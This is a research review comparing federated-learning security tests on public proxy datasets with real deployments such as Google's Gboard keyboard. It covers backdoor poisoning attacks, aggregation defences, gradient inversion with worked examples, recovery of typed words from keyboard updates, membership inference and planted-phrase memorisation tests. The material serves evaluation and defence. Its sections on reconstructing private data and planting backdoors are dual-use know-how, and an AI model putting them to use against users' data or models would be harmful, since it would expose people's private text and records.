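- On CIFAR-10, IMDB and AGNews, several attacks stayed strong. The strongest attacks on the two text datasets did little harm to ordinary accuracy.

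Attack success also varied widely between rounds on the image and tabular datasets, and adding attackers did not always increase it. Chen and colleagues present these results in charts without exact figures.

The collapse on Purchase100 shows why attack success rates should be reported alongside ordinary accuracy. A model that assigned every input to the attacker's class would have 100% attack success without learning any trigger. Something similar may have happened here, although the charts are not enough to confirm it.

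### What changed between the two settings

Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overestimate the risk. Their results support the narrower claim that an attack's success in one simulation does not reliably predict its success in another. They do not show which condition weakened the attacks, because the practical setting combines uneven class proportions across clients, less local training on slower devices and the loss of some updates in transmission. Chen and colleagues also partly attribute the weaker results to random selection of attackers, but they describe random selection as part of their general method, so it cannot explain the difference if both settings used it.

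Data in the practical setting is not very uneven across clients either. Chen and colleagues used a Dirichlet split with alpha 0.9, which gives a CIFAR-10 client about 5.3 effective classes out of ten. On FEMNIST, the idealised setting keeps the dataset's original clients, while the practical setting applies the Dirichlet split. The practical test may therefore have removed the real differences in handwriting between clients that make FEMNIST useful.

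When 1% of clients are attackers, the server selects the only attacker about five times in the last 50 rounds of a text or tabular test. Chance could therefore explain some of the variation in results between different shares of attackers. A single client also cannot carry out a distributed attack. If the trigger has four parts, as in the original version, the tests with one and three attackers had too few attackers to give each a different part.

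The preprint omits the exact triggers, the proportion of poisoned data and the factors by which attackers scaled their updates. It is therefore unclear what an edge case looks like in a table of hospital records, or whether the replacement attack still scaled its updates, which Chen and colleagues elsewhere say a practical attacker should never do. Without scaling, replacement would be close to ordinary data poisoning, and its weakness on the tabular datasets would be little evidence about the datasets themselves. Chen and colleagues also tested untargeted attacks but left out those results as incomplete, so their evidence covers only backdoors.

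### FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with randomly selected attackers

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives exact figures for five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. CIFAR-10 was divided among 100 clients using a Dirichlet split with alpha 0.5, and the server selected 10 of them at random each round. FEMNIST was divided by writer into 3,550 clients, and the server selected 30 at random each round. Attackers controlled 10% of the clients. The attack began on an already trained model and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without attackers.

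The table shows the attack's average success rate over its last 30 rounds, when the server combines updates by plain averaging. The lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack ended that the success rate stayed above 50%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | FEMNIST success | CIFAR-10 lifespan | FEMNIST lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 65.2% | 263 | 48 |
| Distributed patch | 37.8% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
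| Edge-case | 46.6% | 91.6% | 0 | 198 |
| A3FL, an optimised patch | 96.9% | 60.1% | 299 | 40 |
| IBA, a trigger made by a neural network | 100.0% | 97.6% | 299 | 299 |

The edge-case attack rises from second-weakest on CIFAR-10 to second-strongest on FEMNIST, while A3FL drops from second place to fourth. Dao and colleagues attribute A3FL's weakness on FEMNIST to the dataset's small grey images, which give the attacker less to optimise. The attacker can adjust 16 values in the FEMNIST patch (16 grey pixels), compared with 75 on CIFAR-10 (25 pixels with three colour values each). However, the two tests also differ in their models, cohorts and ways of dividing the data, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

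Some of these successes have little to do with poisoning. On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attack began, so a tester should first measure attack success on a clean model. The edge-case lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 is also misleading, because the success rate was already below 50% when the attack ended.

Dao and colleagues attribute the distributed attack's failure to random selection, because its attackers no longer take part together. That does not explain why the attack did better on CIFAR-10, where cohorts averaged one attacker, than on FEMNIST, where they averaged three. The parts of a 16-pixel patch may have been too small to learn.

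A more careful experiment in *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) suggests that the attack's reputation came from an unfair comparison. Earlier researchers compared several attackers, each using part of a trigger, with one attacker using the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang also tested several attackers who all used the whole trigger, and carried out 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Where they tuned both versions equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Their results cover only patches on images, but researchers could use the same approach to change the conditions in Chen and colleagues' practical setting one at a time.

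The BackFed figures also help settle the dispute over norm bounding. When attackers sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round, norm bounding reduced the success rate of a fixed patch from 99.4% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.5% on handwriting. It made little difference against attackers who poisoned their data over many rounds without enlarging their updates.

| Aggregation rule | Fixed patch, CIFAR-10 | Fixed patch, FEMNIST | Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | Edge-case, FEMNIST |
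|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 65.2% | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 66.9% | 46.8% | 93.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 85.6% | 57.3% | 93.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 96.5% |

Krum stopped the fixed-patch attack on both datasets. It helped somewhat against the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 but not on FEMNIST. The trimmed mean made all of these attacks more successful, possibly because it discarded values from honest clients that would have countered the backdoor.

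Although Dao and colleagues selected clients at random, their attackers controlled 10% of all clients, far more than is likely for a large keyboard app. They acknowledge that their settings may not match real deployments. They also found that bugs had affected earlier results. For example, the published code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and fixing this made the attack much weaker.

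### From handwriting to keyboards and speech

As with untargeted attacks, FEMNIST is well suited to testing whether a server stops greatly enlarged updates. It can also be used to study how honest clients erase a backdoor. For example, a tester could target an unusual way of writing 7 and vary how many honest writers share it. Each writer has to remain a single client, because splitting the data by label could make the backdoor look easier to erase.

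A keyboard gives an attacker many more rare inputs than FEMNIST does. FEMNIST's average letter class has about 7,900 images, whereas a 50,000-word vocabulary contains many words that few people type. The attacker also needs no access to the victim's phone after training, because the backdoor works whenever someone types the trigger phrase. A patch backdoor in FEMNIST works only if someone adds the patch to an image, so edge-case tests resemble the threat to a keyboard more closely than patch tests do.

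Results on text suggest that such backdoors can last. In tests by Dao and colleagues on Reddit and Sentiment140, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack ended. But the attackers again controlled 10% of clients and used model replacement against a server without norm bounding. The text and image results therefore cannot show how much of the difference between them comes from the data.

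Gboard's protections would make the same attack harder. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise on Reddit with 1,000 clients in a round, and found that the backdoor remained effective if attackers made up at least 5% of the cohort. In the Spanish keyboard model's cohort of 6,500, 5% would be 325 phones. An attacker who controlled 0.1% of the population would have six or seven phones in the cohort on average. That test covered a single round, but Wang and colleagues found that attackers who participate infrequently can build up a backdoor over a long run. A test closer to Gboard's conditions would use Reddit or Stack Overflow, with Gboard's clipping, noise and limit on repeat contributions, and few attackers over about 1,900 rounds.

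FEMNIST is even less informative about speech, which none of these studies tested. A patch of pixels is identical every time, but a spoken phrase changes with the speaker, the microphone and the background noise. A sound trigger might therefore fail more often, or training on similar sounds from honest clients might erase the backdoor. A tester would need recordings grouped by speaker to find out.

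## Attacks that recover private data: image tests and text on phones

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of a client's data from the update it sends. A gradient lists how the model's error changes with each parameter, and clients build their updates from gradients. Most tests use small images and assume that the operator follows the training procedure but studies every update.

### How an update reveals an example

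Consider a one-layer model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs x plus a constant b, and trains to reduce half the squared error. Write e for its prediction on one example minus the correct answer. The gradients are then

gradient for the weights = e × x

gradient for b = e

The weight gradients are the input x multiplied by e, and the bias gradient is e, so the server can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to get x exactly. Suppose a three-pixel image has brightness values 0.2, 0.9 and 0, and e is −0.5. The weight gradients are −0.10, −0.45 and 0, and dividing them by −0.5 gives back the image. The update is the gradient times a learning rate, which cancels in the division. Norm bounding also multiplies the whole update by one factor, so it does not hide the image either.

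The calculation fails when the batch contains a second example. The table adds an image with brightness values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, for which e is 0.3.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of first image | −0.10 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gradient of second image | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 0.14 | −0.42 | 0.18 | −0.2 |
| Sum divided by its entry for b | −0.7 | 2.1 | −0.9 | |

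The result matches neither image and is not even a possible one, since brightness lies between 0 and 1.

Larger models can still leak individual examples. In a common design, an example that does not activate a neuron adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example activates a first-layer neuron, an attacker can therefore recover that example from the neuron's gradient, whatever the batch size. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, collect these examples, subtract their contribution from the gradient, and look for neurons that now have only one example left. They repeat this until no such neuron remains. The attack recovers the unusual examples in a batch first, because they activate neurons that the others do not.

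Attackers usually use gradient matching against deeper networks. They start from a random image, compute the gradient it would produce in the same model, and adjust the image until its gradient resembles the client's.

### Batches, local steps and cohorts

Gradient matching becomes harder as the number of unknown values grows. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derive an upper bound on the error that increases with the square root of both the batch size and the number of values per image. Increasing the batch from one image to 50 multiplies that part of the bound by about seven. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, prove that if a batch contains more values than the model has parameters, at least one other batch produces exactly the same gradient.

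Recovering private data is also harder when a client takes several local steps. The client computes each gradient after the first at parameters the server never receives, and it sends the server only the total change.

Aggregating updates over a cohort has an effect similar to using a much larger batch. If 50 clients with 20 images each take one step, secure aggregation gives the server the gradient of 1,000 pooled images. On batches of 1,024, the method of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered at most 4% of the examples on any of eight datasets when the server did not tamper with the model. The server also could not tell which client an example came from. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on sums over many clients as an unresolved problem.

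A server can do better by tampering with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjusted the first layer so that many neurons each respond to only a few examples, and recovered about a third of 1,024 handwritten characters from EMNIST and nearly half of 1,024 CIFAR-10 photographs. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes. But on a phone, the company that runs the server usually also writes the app that would have to check for them.

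### Recent tests on images

Researchers often test gradient inversion under conditions that help the attacker. *CENSOR* (2025) compares five attacks with one image per update in the first five epochs of training and describes one image as the easiest setting. *GUIDE* (2025) calls single-image updates unrealistic for practical deployments.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues kept those favourable conditions but used modern networks. The table combines their results with those of two other groups. In every row, the attacker only observes.

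| Study | Dataset and image size | Images per batch | Local steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1 | 1 | partial image from one of five networks |
| Valadi and colleagues | ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 2 | 1 | noise, from the network that had leaked |
| Valadi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1 | 1 | accurate images from two of five adapted networks |
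| Du and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4 | 1 | recognisable images |
| Du and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 4 | 4 | unrecognisable images |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | ImageNet, no size given | 128 | 1 | 95% of images, exactly |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | EMNIST, no size given | 128 | 1 | 2% of images, exactly |

The SwinV2-T network resisted attack at full size but leaked data after Valadi and colleagues adapted it to CIFAR-10's small images. They also tested two versions of an older network, ResNet-18, that differ only in the order of operations inside each block, and only one leaked recognisable CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that gradient matching is unlikely to work against modern image models in their normal configurations. However, they used a single target image in each setting and excluded attackers who have a generative model trained on similar pictures.

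The high ImageNet figure from Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi does not contradict this, because they attacked an untrained two-layer network whose first layer connects every pixel to every neuron. Image networks normally begin with a different kind of layer, which their method does not yet cover. They state in their introduction that the passive attack recovers 94 to 100% on image datasets at batch sizes up to 128, but their results support this only for ImageNet and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovers 67% at a batch size of 128.

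Local steps protect data less reliably than they appear to in the table. Dimitrov and colleagues attacked FEMNIST clients that each held 50 images. They simulated the client's whole training run and adjusted their guessed images until the simulated update matched the real one. The table gives the share of images they recovered when they also had to work out the labels.

| Passes over the data | Images per batch | Local steps | FEMNIST | CIFAR-100 |
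|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 37.2% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 48.5% | 46.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 21.4% | 6.7% |

Ten passes over the data leaked more than one pass did, probably because each image then influenced the update ten times. Du and colleagues found that recovery failed after a few steps, even when the attacker knew the batch size. The two groups measured success differently, so some images that Dimitrov and colleagues counted as recovered might have failed Du and colleagues' test. Their attacker also knew the client's training settings, and the network was untrained.

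### What FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 supply by default

Small images are the attacker's main advantage. A FEMNIST image has 784 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, nearly four times as many unknown values as a FEMNIST client with 50 images. In one-step tests by Du and colleagues, attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30.

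Test setups often favor the attacker in other ways. Splitting FEMNIST's writers into 34,000 clients leaves each client with about 20 images. Because the dataset has 62 classes, most of a client's images then have different labels, which helps the attacker, since Guo and colleagues found that repeated labels make recovery harder. A very uneven Dirichlet split makes recovery harder because it fills a client with one class. Small datasets also encourage researchers to train small networks from scratch. Du and colleagues tested nine image networks on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks worked only early in training. For one network, recovery failed after about 15 of 100 rounds. Gboard's models are already trained on web text before federated learning begins, so even their first federated round is not early in training.

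Neither dataset shows how much harm a recovered image would do. Du and colleagues recovered the outlines of clocks from ImageNet photographs but not the time they showed. A recovered photograph of a letter or a bank card might similarly lose the part that matters, whereas a FEMNIST digit can still be readable when blurred.

### The attack on Google's keyboard model

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app and showed that its updates reveal typed words almost directly. The model has a dictionary of 9,502 words and, for each word, an output parameter called a bias that raises or lowers the word's score everywhere. Their derivation implies that after one training step over a client's text,

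change in a word's bias = learning rate × (times typed − times expected)

The expected number is the sum of the probabilities the model gave the word at each position. Here is an invented example with a learning rate of 0.001.

| Word | Times expected | Times typed | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 2 | −0.002 |
| clinic | 0.01 | 1 | +0.00099 |
| tango | 0.01 | 0 | −0.00001 |

The server picks out the words whose bias has risen. It would miss "the", which this person typed less often than expected, but find "clinic", which says much more about them. In the paper's own example, the sentence "learning online is not so private", the method finds all six words and no others. (Suliman and Leith print the changes with a minus sign, although their update rule makes them positive.)

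The set of words has no order, so they use the client's updated model to put sentences together:

1. Start a sentence with one of the recovered words.
2. Ask the updated model for the most likely next word, allowing only recovered words, and repeat until the sentence ends.
3. Do this once for every recovered word.
4. Rank the sentences by how much less they surprise the updated model than the original one, and keep the top ones.

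They computed the updates themselves from a public collection of American text messages, using 16 to 256 sentences of four words each. Word recovery stayed high regardless of the number of sentences, the batch size or the number of passes, though they give the scores only in charts. Words outside the dictionary, such as unusual names and slang, appear only as "unknown". Sentence recovery improved with more local training, up to 1,000 passes, which seems far more than an idle phone would do. After a single pass, exaggerating the update sometimes still produced good sentences.

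A phone can hide the typed words by adding enough noise. In one test, a little noise made about 600 words look typed when only about 300 were. The words actually typed had larger changes, so a simple threshold removed most of the false ones. Adding noise once to the finished update drastically reduced recovery when the standard deviation was 0.01 or more. Suliman and Leith argue that noise strong enough to stop the attack would ruin the model. That may be too pessimistic, because averaging over 6,500 phones would shrink independent noise about 81-fold.

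### What the attack assumes about aggregation

The attack needs one person's update, which secure aggregation would hide from the server. Suliman and Leith wrote that, to their knowledge, Gboard did not use secure aggregation. A later Google white paper by Zhang and colleagues describes bringing it to the keyboard, and some models have since used it. Without secure aggregation, noise that the server adds to the sum would not prevent the attack, because the server would already have seen the individual updates.

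With secure aggregation, the same subtraction would show only which words the whole cohort typed more often than expected. If each of 6,500 phones supplied 400 four-word sentences, the total would be about 10 million words, an average of more than 1,000 per dictionary entry. Learning that someone among 6,500 people typed "clinic" reveals very little about any of them.

Suliman and Leith object that Google also runs the system that verifies the phones taking part, so a dishonest server could invent all the other participants and isolate one person's update. They are right that users would still have to trust Google. But their attack assumes an operator who follows the rules, and secure aggregation works against that operator.

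### Typed words are the labels

Image tests miss this leak because they treat labels as secondary. In their main tests, Valadi and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Du and colleagues all assume that the attacker already knows or can infer the labels, and they measure how well the attack reconstructs the image. In next-word prediction, the label is the next word the person typed, so an image test with known labels gives the attacker the information that a keyboard should protect.

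FEMNIST can still give a rough warning about text leaks if testers report label recovery separately from image recovery. After 100 local steps, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered roughly 90% of a client's 50 labels but only half of the images. After 500 steps, they recovered about 72% of the labels and 21% of the images. An update from a phone's keyboard may therefore leak text even under conditions that would protect a photograph.

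Gradient matching works poorly on text because words are discrete, so an attacker cannot adjust them gradually like pixels. When Suliman and Leith tried it on "how are you", they recovered "how are venue" after 1,000 adjustments. A tester who ran only an image attack on a keyboard model would conclude that the model was fairly safe.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so the simplest attack checks whether the error on the record is below some threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025), which uses Purchase100 and CIFAR-10, measures the attacker's advantage:

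advantage = share of members flagged − share of non-members flagged

An attack that flags 59% of members and 41% of non-members has an advantage of 18 percentage points. If half the candidates are members, it is right 59% of the time. But if only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, it flags 59 members and 4,059 non-members, so only 1.4% of the candidates it flags are members. Researchers therefore also report how many members an attack finds when it flags very few non-members.

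Success depends mainly on how much better the model does on its training data than on new data. *PQFed* (2025) notes that models with a large gap, or with small training sets, are especially vulnerable. Models trained on Texas100 are likely to have such a gap because the dataset has relatively few records, each with thousands of features. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) reports scores, with 1 being perfect, for several attacks under plain averaging with IID clients. A passive attack scored about the same on Texas100's tabular data (0.59) as on CIFAR-10's photographs (0.58). The choice of dataset mattered more for attacks that also manipulate training. Two of these scored 0.72 and 0.74 on Texas100 but only 0.60 on CIFAR-10, and the strongest attack reached 0.79 on Texas100.

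*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* reports that defences which train a second model on the first one's outputs typically cut attack accuracy to 50–55%, but slightly reduce the model's accuracy on Purchase data.

Secure aggregation offers little protection here because the attacker can work from the finished model. Suliman and Leith obtained Gboard's model from an ordinary copy of the app, so an outsider could try membership inference or look for memorised phrases without seeing any updates.

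### People with many records

*Res-MIA* (2026) distinguishes attacks on single records from attacks that ask whether a particular client took part. In Purchase100, each record is one shopper's history, so finding a record means finding a person. A phone owner has hundreds of sentences, and weak evidence from each can add up. Suppose the model's error is, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation lower on a participant's sentence than on a non-participant's. An attacker who judges one sentence is right about 52% of the time. Over 400 independent sentences, the difference grows to 0.1 × √400 = 2 standard deviations, and the attacker is right 84% of the time.

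One person's sentences are not independent, and few attackers have 400 of them, so the real gain would be smaller. A large training set also lowers the risk to each sentence. The Spanish keyboard population could supply about 1.7 billion sentences to a model with at most 4.4 million parameters, so the model would have much less room to memorise any one sentence than a Purchase100 model has to memorise any one of its 197,324 records. Scores on Purchase100 therefore probably overstate the risk to a single sentence, and they cannot measure the risk to the person who wrote it.

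Differential privacy directly limits this attack when it covers everything one phone contributes. Under the strongest guarantee among the 2023 Gboard models, one phone's participation can make an outcome up to about 89 times as likely. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-participants could therefore, in principle, correctly identify up to 89% of participants. The true figure is probably far lower, but the guarantee alone does not prove that it is.

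In Texas100, the same patient may appear in several records, so a random split can put one hospital stay in the training data and another among the supposed non-members. An attack that recognises the patient would then be scored as wrong.

### When the proxies mislead

Tests on FEMNIST or CIFAR-10 probably overstate the risk from gradient matching for an app that trains a modern network on full-size photographs, especially if the tests use untrained models and one image per update. They can understate the risk for models with a fully connected first layer, where an exact attack recovered far more from ImageNet than from handwriting. Valadi and colleagues also warn that common medical systems, with small networks and low-resolution scans, resemble the setups that leaked data.

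Image tests understate the risk for a keyboard whose server sees individual updates. Once secure aggregation combines updates from thousands of phones, tests on a single client's update, whether from images or text, overstate what a server that follows the rules could learn. A realistic test for the Spanish model would start from a trained word model, treat each Stack Overflow user as one client, and measure word recovery both from single updates and from the sum of a cohort's updates.

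Regulators already act on such evidence. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the model updates might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tables of patient records, so attacks on photographs could not show whether that concern was justified.

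## Checking a public dataset against a real deployment

Few published studies have used public and production data in the same experiments. Most compared ordinary training methods, not attacks, and used production data that a company had already collected. Two Google studies from 2020 come closest to a security comparison. Researchers planted random phrases in the training data of a keyboard model, first in a simulation on Stack Overflow data and then in live training of Gboard.

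### Training with the limits of real phones

For *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) recorded when 136,000 phones were idle, charging and on wi-fi during one week. The phones belonged to users of a keyboard app, mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The researchers then simulated federated learning with clients that were all mid-range phones and always available. They also simulated it with clients that each had a real phone's record of availability and a realistic speed, so a client could drop out or miss a deadline. The speeds are rough estimates, because the researchers measured only three phone models and matched more than a thousand others to them.

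They used three public datasets and a private one, M-Type, which contains text typed by the app's own users.

| Dataset | Type of data | Average loss of accuracy with real phones' limits |
|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | handwriting, public | 2.3% |
| CelebA | faces, public | 0.5% |
| Reddit | comments, public | 4% |
| M-Type | typed text, private | 9.2% |

These drops must be percentages of the original accuracy, not percentage points, because the M-Type model was right only 8 to 10% of the time. Accuracy fell on every dataset, so the public data correctly showed the direction of the change. But the drop on Reddit, the public dataset closest to M-Type, was less than half the drop on M-Type.

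The ranking of methods changed too. Yang and colleagues tested three ways of compressing updates on FEMNIST and M-Type. The table shows accuracy under the limits of real phones.

| Method | FEMNIST | M-Type |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 83.0% | 9.28% |
| Structured Updates | 83.2% | 9.08% |
| Gradient Dropping | 81.5% | 8.27% |
| SignSGD | 76.3% | 9.55% |

SignSGD ranked last on FEMNIST and first on M-Type. It matters for security because clients send only the direction in which each parameter should move, so no client can send a huge value. A tester who used only FEMNIST would conclude that this protection lowers accuracy by nearly 7 points, but it did not lower accuracy on the real keyboard data. However, the two datasets also differ in task and model. Reddit might have given the right ranking, but Yang and colleagues left out the Reddit compression results for lack of space.

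They also used M-Type to check the common practice of assigning phone records to clients at random. Researchers who add phone records to a public dataset have to do this, even though it ignores any link between how people use their phones and what they type. For M-Type, the researchers knew which record belonged to which user, and assigning the records at random instead made little difference compared with adding the phones' limits at all. They released the phone records but not the text, so other testers can combine the records with the Stack Overflow or Reddit datasets.

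### Federated meta-learning on public and production data

In federated meta-learning, the server trains a starting model that each client can adapt to its own data in a few steps. Chen, Luo and colleagues (*Federated Meta-Learning with Fast Convergence and Efficient Communication*, 2018) tested this method on three LEAF datasets and on production data from 9,369 clients. The production task was to recommend mobile services from 6.4 million records of past use.

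The fairest comparison is with an ordinary federated model that each client also adapts to its own data. The table shows how many percentage points the better of two meta-learning methods, MAML and Meta-SGD, gained over that model. "Little" means new clients adapted the model with 20% of their records (5% for the production data), and "much" means 90% (80% for the production data).

| Dataset | Gain with little local data | Gain with much local data |
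|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Shakespeare | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Sentiment140 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Production data | 6.6 | 9.5 |

Meta-learning came out ahead on the production data, as it had on the public datasets. But when clients had more of their own data, its advantage shrank on the public datasets and grew on the production data. Part of the production gain may come from the models themselves, since the ordinary federated model had to choose among all the services, while the meta-learning models were much smaller and chose among 40.

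The production test also included models that each client trained alone, which the LEAF tests left out. When clients had a lot of local data, the best of these models reached 83.8%, well above the ordinary federated model (76.7%) and close to the best meta-learning result (86.2%). A reader of only the public results would not have known that clients could do so well without federated learning. Chen, Luo and colleagues ran all these tests on recorded data and left a live test to future work.

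### Public data as a guide to training settings

Operators often use public data to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the size of each training step. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022), Kuo, Thaker and colleagues tested how well this works by training models with 128 random combinations of five settings and comparing the results across datasets.

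Settings that worked well on CIFAR-10 usually worked well on FEMNIST, and those that worked well on Stack Overflow usually worked well on Reddit. The datasets in each pair shared a task and a model design. Choosing settings on a mismatched dataset could be worse than choosing at random. But when privacy noise made measurements on the clients' own data very unreliable, choosing settings on even a poorly matched public dataset could work better than relying on those measurements.

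This is indirect evidence about deployments, because all four datasets are public and Kuo and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy. Settings that transfer well between two datasets for accuracy do not necessarily make an attack equally harmful on both.

In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (2020), Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues at Google chose their settings on Stack Overflow and reused them to train a Spanish keyboard model on real phones. The model's top suggestion was right 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the model it was meant to replace. The same settings had given 24.2% on Stack Overflow. The settings transferred well enough to produce a better keyboard, but the accuracy on Stack Overflow did not predict the accuracy on phones. Nobody tried other settings on the phones, so better ones may exist.

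*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) warned that proxy data would produce inferior models. The keyboard result does not contradict this, because Google used Stack Overflow only to choose the settings.

### Planted phrases on Stack Overflow and in Gboard

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a way to measure how much a model memorises. The tester plants random phrases, called canaries, in the training data and checks whether the model has learned them. One phrase from the Gboard test was "domicilio mariposa haberlo cercanas partido", five unrelated Spanish words. Hardly anyone would type that by chance, so a model that completes it must have learned it from the planted copies.

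Both Google studies used five-word phrases and the same type of small keyboard model, and tested for memorisation in two ways. In the ranking test, the tester compares the phrase's real ending with 2 million random endings and counts the phrase as memorised if the model gives the real ending the highest probability. In the extraction test, the tester gives the model only the first word or two and searches for the most likely continuations. Extraction is harder because the tester does not supply the ending.

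For the simulation in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) split the text of Stack Overflow's heavier users into 392,000 clients with about 2,000 words each and planted 90 phrases in the data. The table shows how many of these phrases the model memorised when each training round used 5,000 clients.

| Training | Ranked first | Extracted |
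|---|---|---|
| Text shuffled among clients, no protection | 65 | 58 |
| Text grouped by user, no protection | 26 | 2 |
| Text grouped by user, clipping only | 11 | 0 |
| Text grouped by user, clipping and noise | 12 | 0 |

Grouping the text by user reduced memorisation more than adding clipping and noise did. Shuffling the text also scattered each phrase's copies across many clients, which probably explains much of the difference. A tester who used IID clients would have greatly overestimated how much the model memorises.

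Ramaswamy and colleagues then planted 27 phrases in live Gboard training. They could not put phrases on people's phones, so they created 189 synthetic devices that joined the training alongside real ones. Each device held 200 sentences, of which 1, 14 or all 200 were copies of one phrase, and 1, 4 or 16 devices shared each phrase. The main differences from the protected simulation were these:

| | Stack Overflow simulation | Live Gboard training |
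|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Spanish |
| Population | 392,000 | about 4 million, by Google's best estimate |
| Cohort | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Rounds | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Clipping limit | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noise multiplier | 1 | 0.8 |
| Clients sharing a phrase | 4 to 103 | 1, 4 or 16 |
| Rounds per client with a phrase | about 100 | about 1,150 |

The synthetic devices were always available and ignored the timer that keeps real phones from returning too soon, so they took part 10 to 100 times as often as real phones. The researchers chose this setup to overestimate the risk.

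The live model gave up 7 of the 27 phrases in the extraction test.

| Devices sharing the phrase | 1 copy each | 14 copies each | 200 copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The model memorised no phrase that only one device held, even when that device held nothing else. This is expected under differential privacy, because its guarantee covers one person and weakens quickly for groups. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculate that an ε of 1 for one user becomes an ε of 16 for 16 users, with a δ of 0.53, which is very weak protection.

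### How far the two tests agree

In the raw results with clipping and noise, the extraction test recovered no phrases from the simulated model but about a quarter of them from the live one. The live devices contributed far more often, so it is fairer to compare phrases by the number of clients that share them multiplied by the number of rounds in which each client took part. The table uses results from the ranking test.

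| Test | Clients sharing the phrase | Total contributions | Phrases ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | about 8 | about 800 | none |
| Gboard | 1 | 1,150 | none of 9 |
| Gboard | 4 | 4,600 | 1 of 9 |
| Stack Overflow | about 78 | about 8,000 | some |
| Gboard | 16 | 18,400 | 6 of 9 |

In both the Stack Overflow test and the live test, memorisation began between roughly 1,000 and 8,000 contributions. This is some support for using Stack Overflow as a proxy, but the agreement is loose. The clipping limits differed by a factor of four, and the live test was run only once, with only three phrases for each combination.

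The extraction results from the simulation and the live test differ more. The live test gave the model two words and accepted any of its five most likely continuations. In the simulation, Thakkar and colleagues gave the model one word and accepted only the most likely continuation, although a workshop version of the paper, *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning* (2020), says they accepted the top five. The easier live test could account for some of the difference.

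The number of copies is also an imperfect measure of dose. Among phrases on four live devices, the model learned those with 14 copies better than those with 200. Each group had only three phrases, so this could be chance. But *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that, even at a fixed dose, memorisation changes with where the copies appear, how far apart they are and which other phrases the tester plants. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data* (2025) adds that planted phrases are poorly suited to detecting memorisation across clients, in which one person's text prompts the model to produce another's.

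### What the Gboard test implies about poisoning

A limited search found no published study that tested the same poisoning attack on both a proxy dataset and a live or private one. A wider search might find one, most likely in research on recommendation systems, where companies often hold their own click records. For example, *UA-FedRec* (2022) describes an untargeted attack on federated news recommendation.

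The planted phrases in Gboard come close to an attack on a real deployment, although Ramaswamy and colleagues did not present them as one. A synthetic device with a planted phrase behaves like a device that a data poisoner would use to insert a backdoor.

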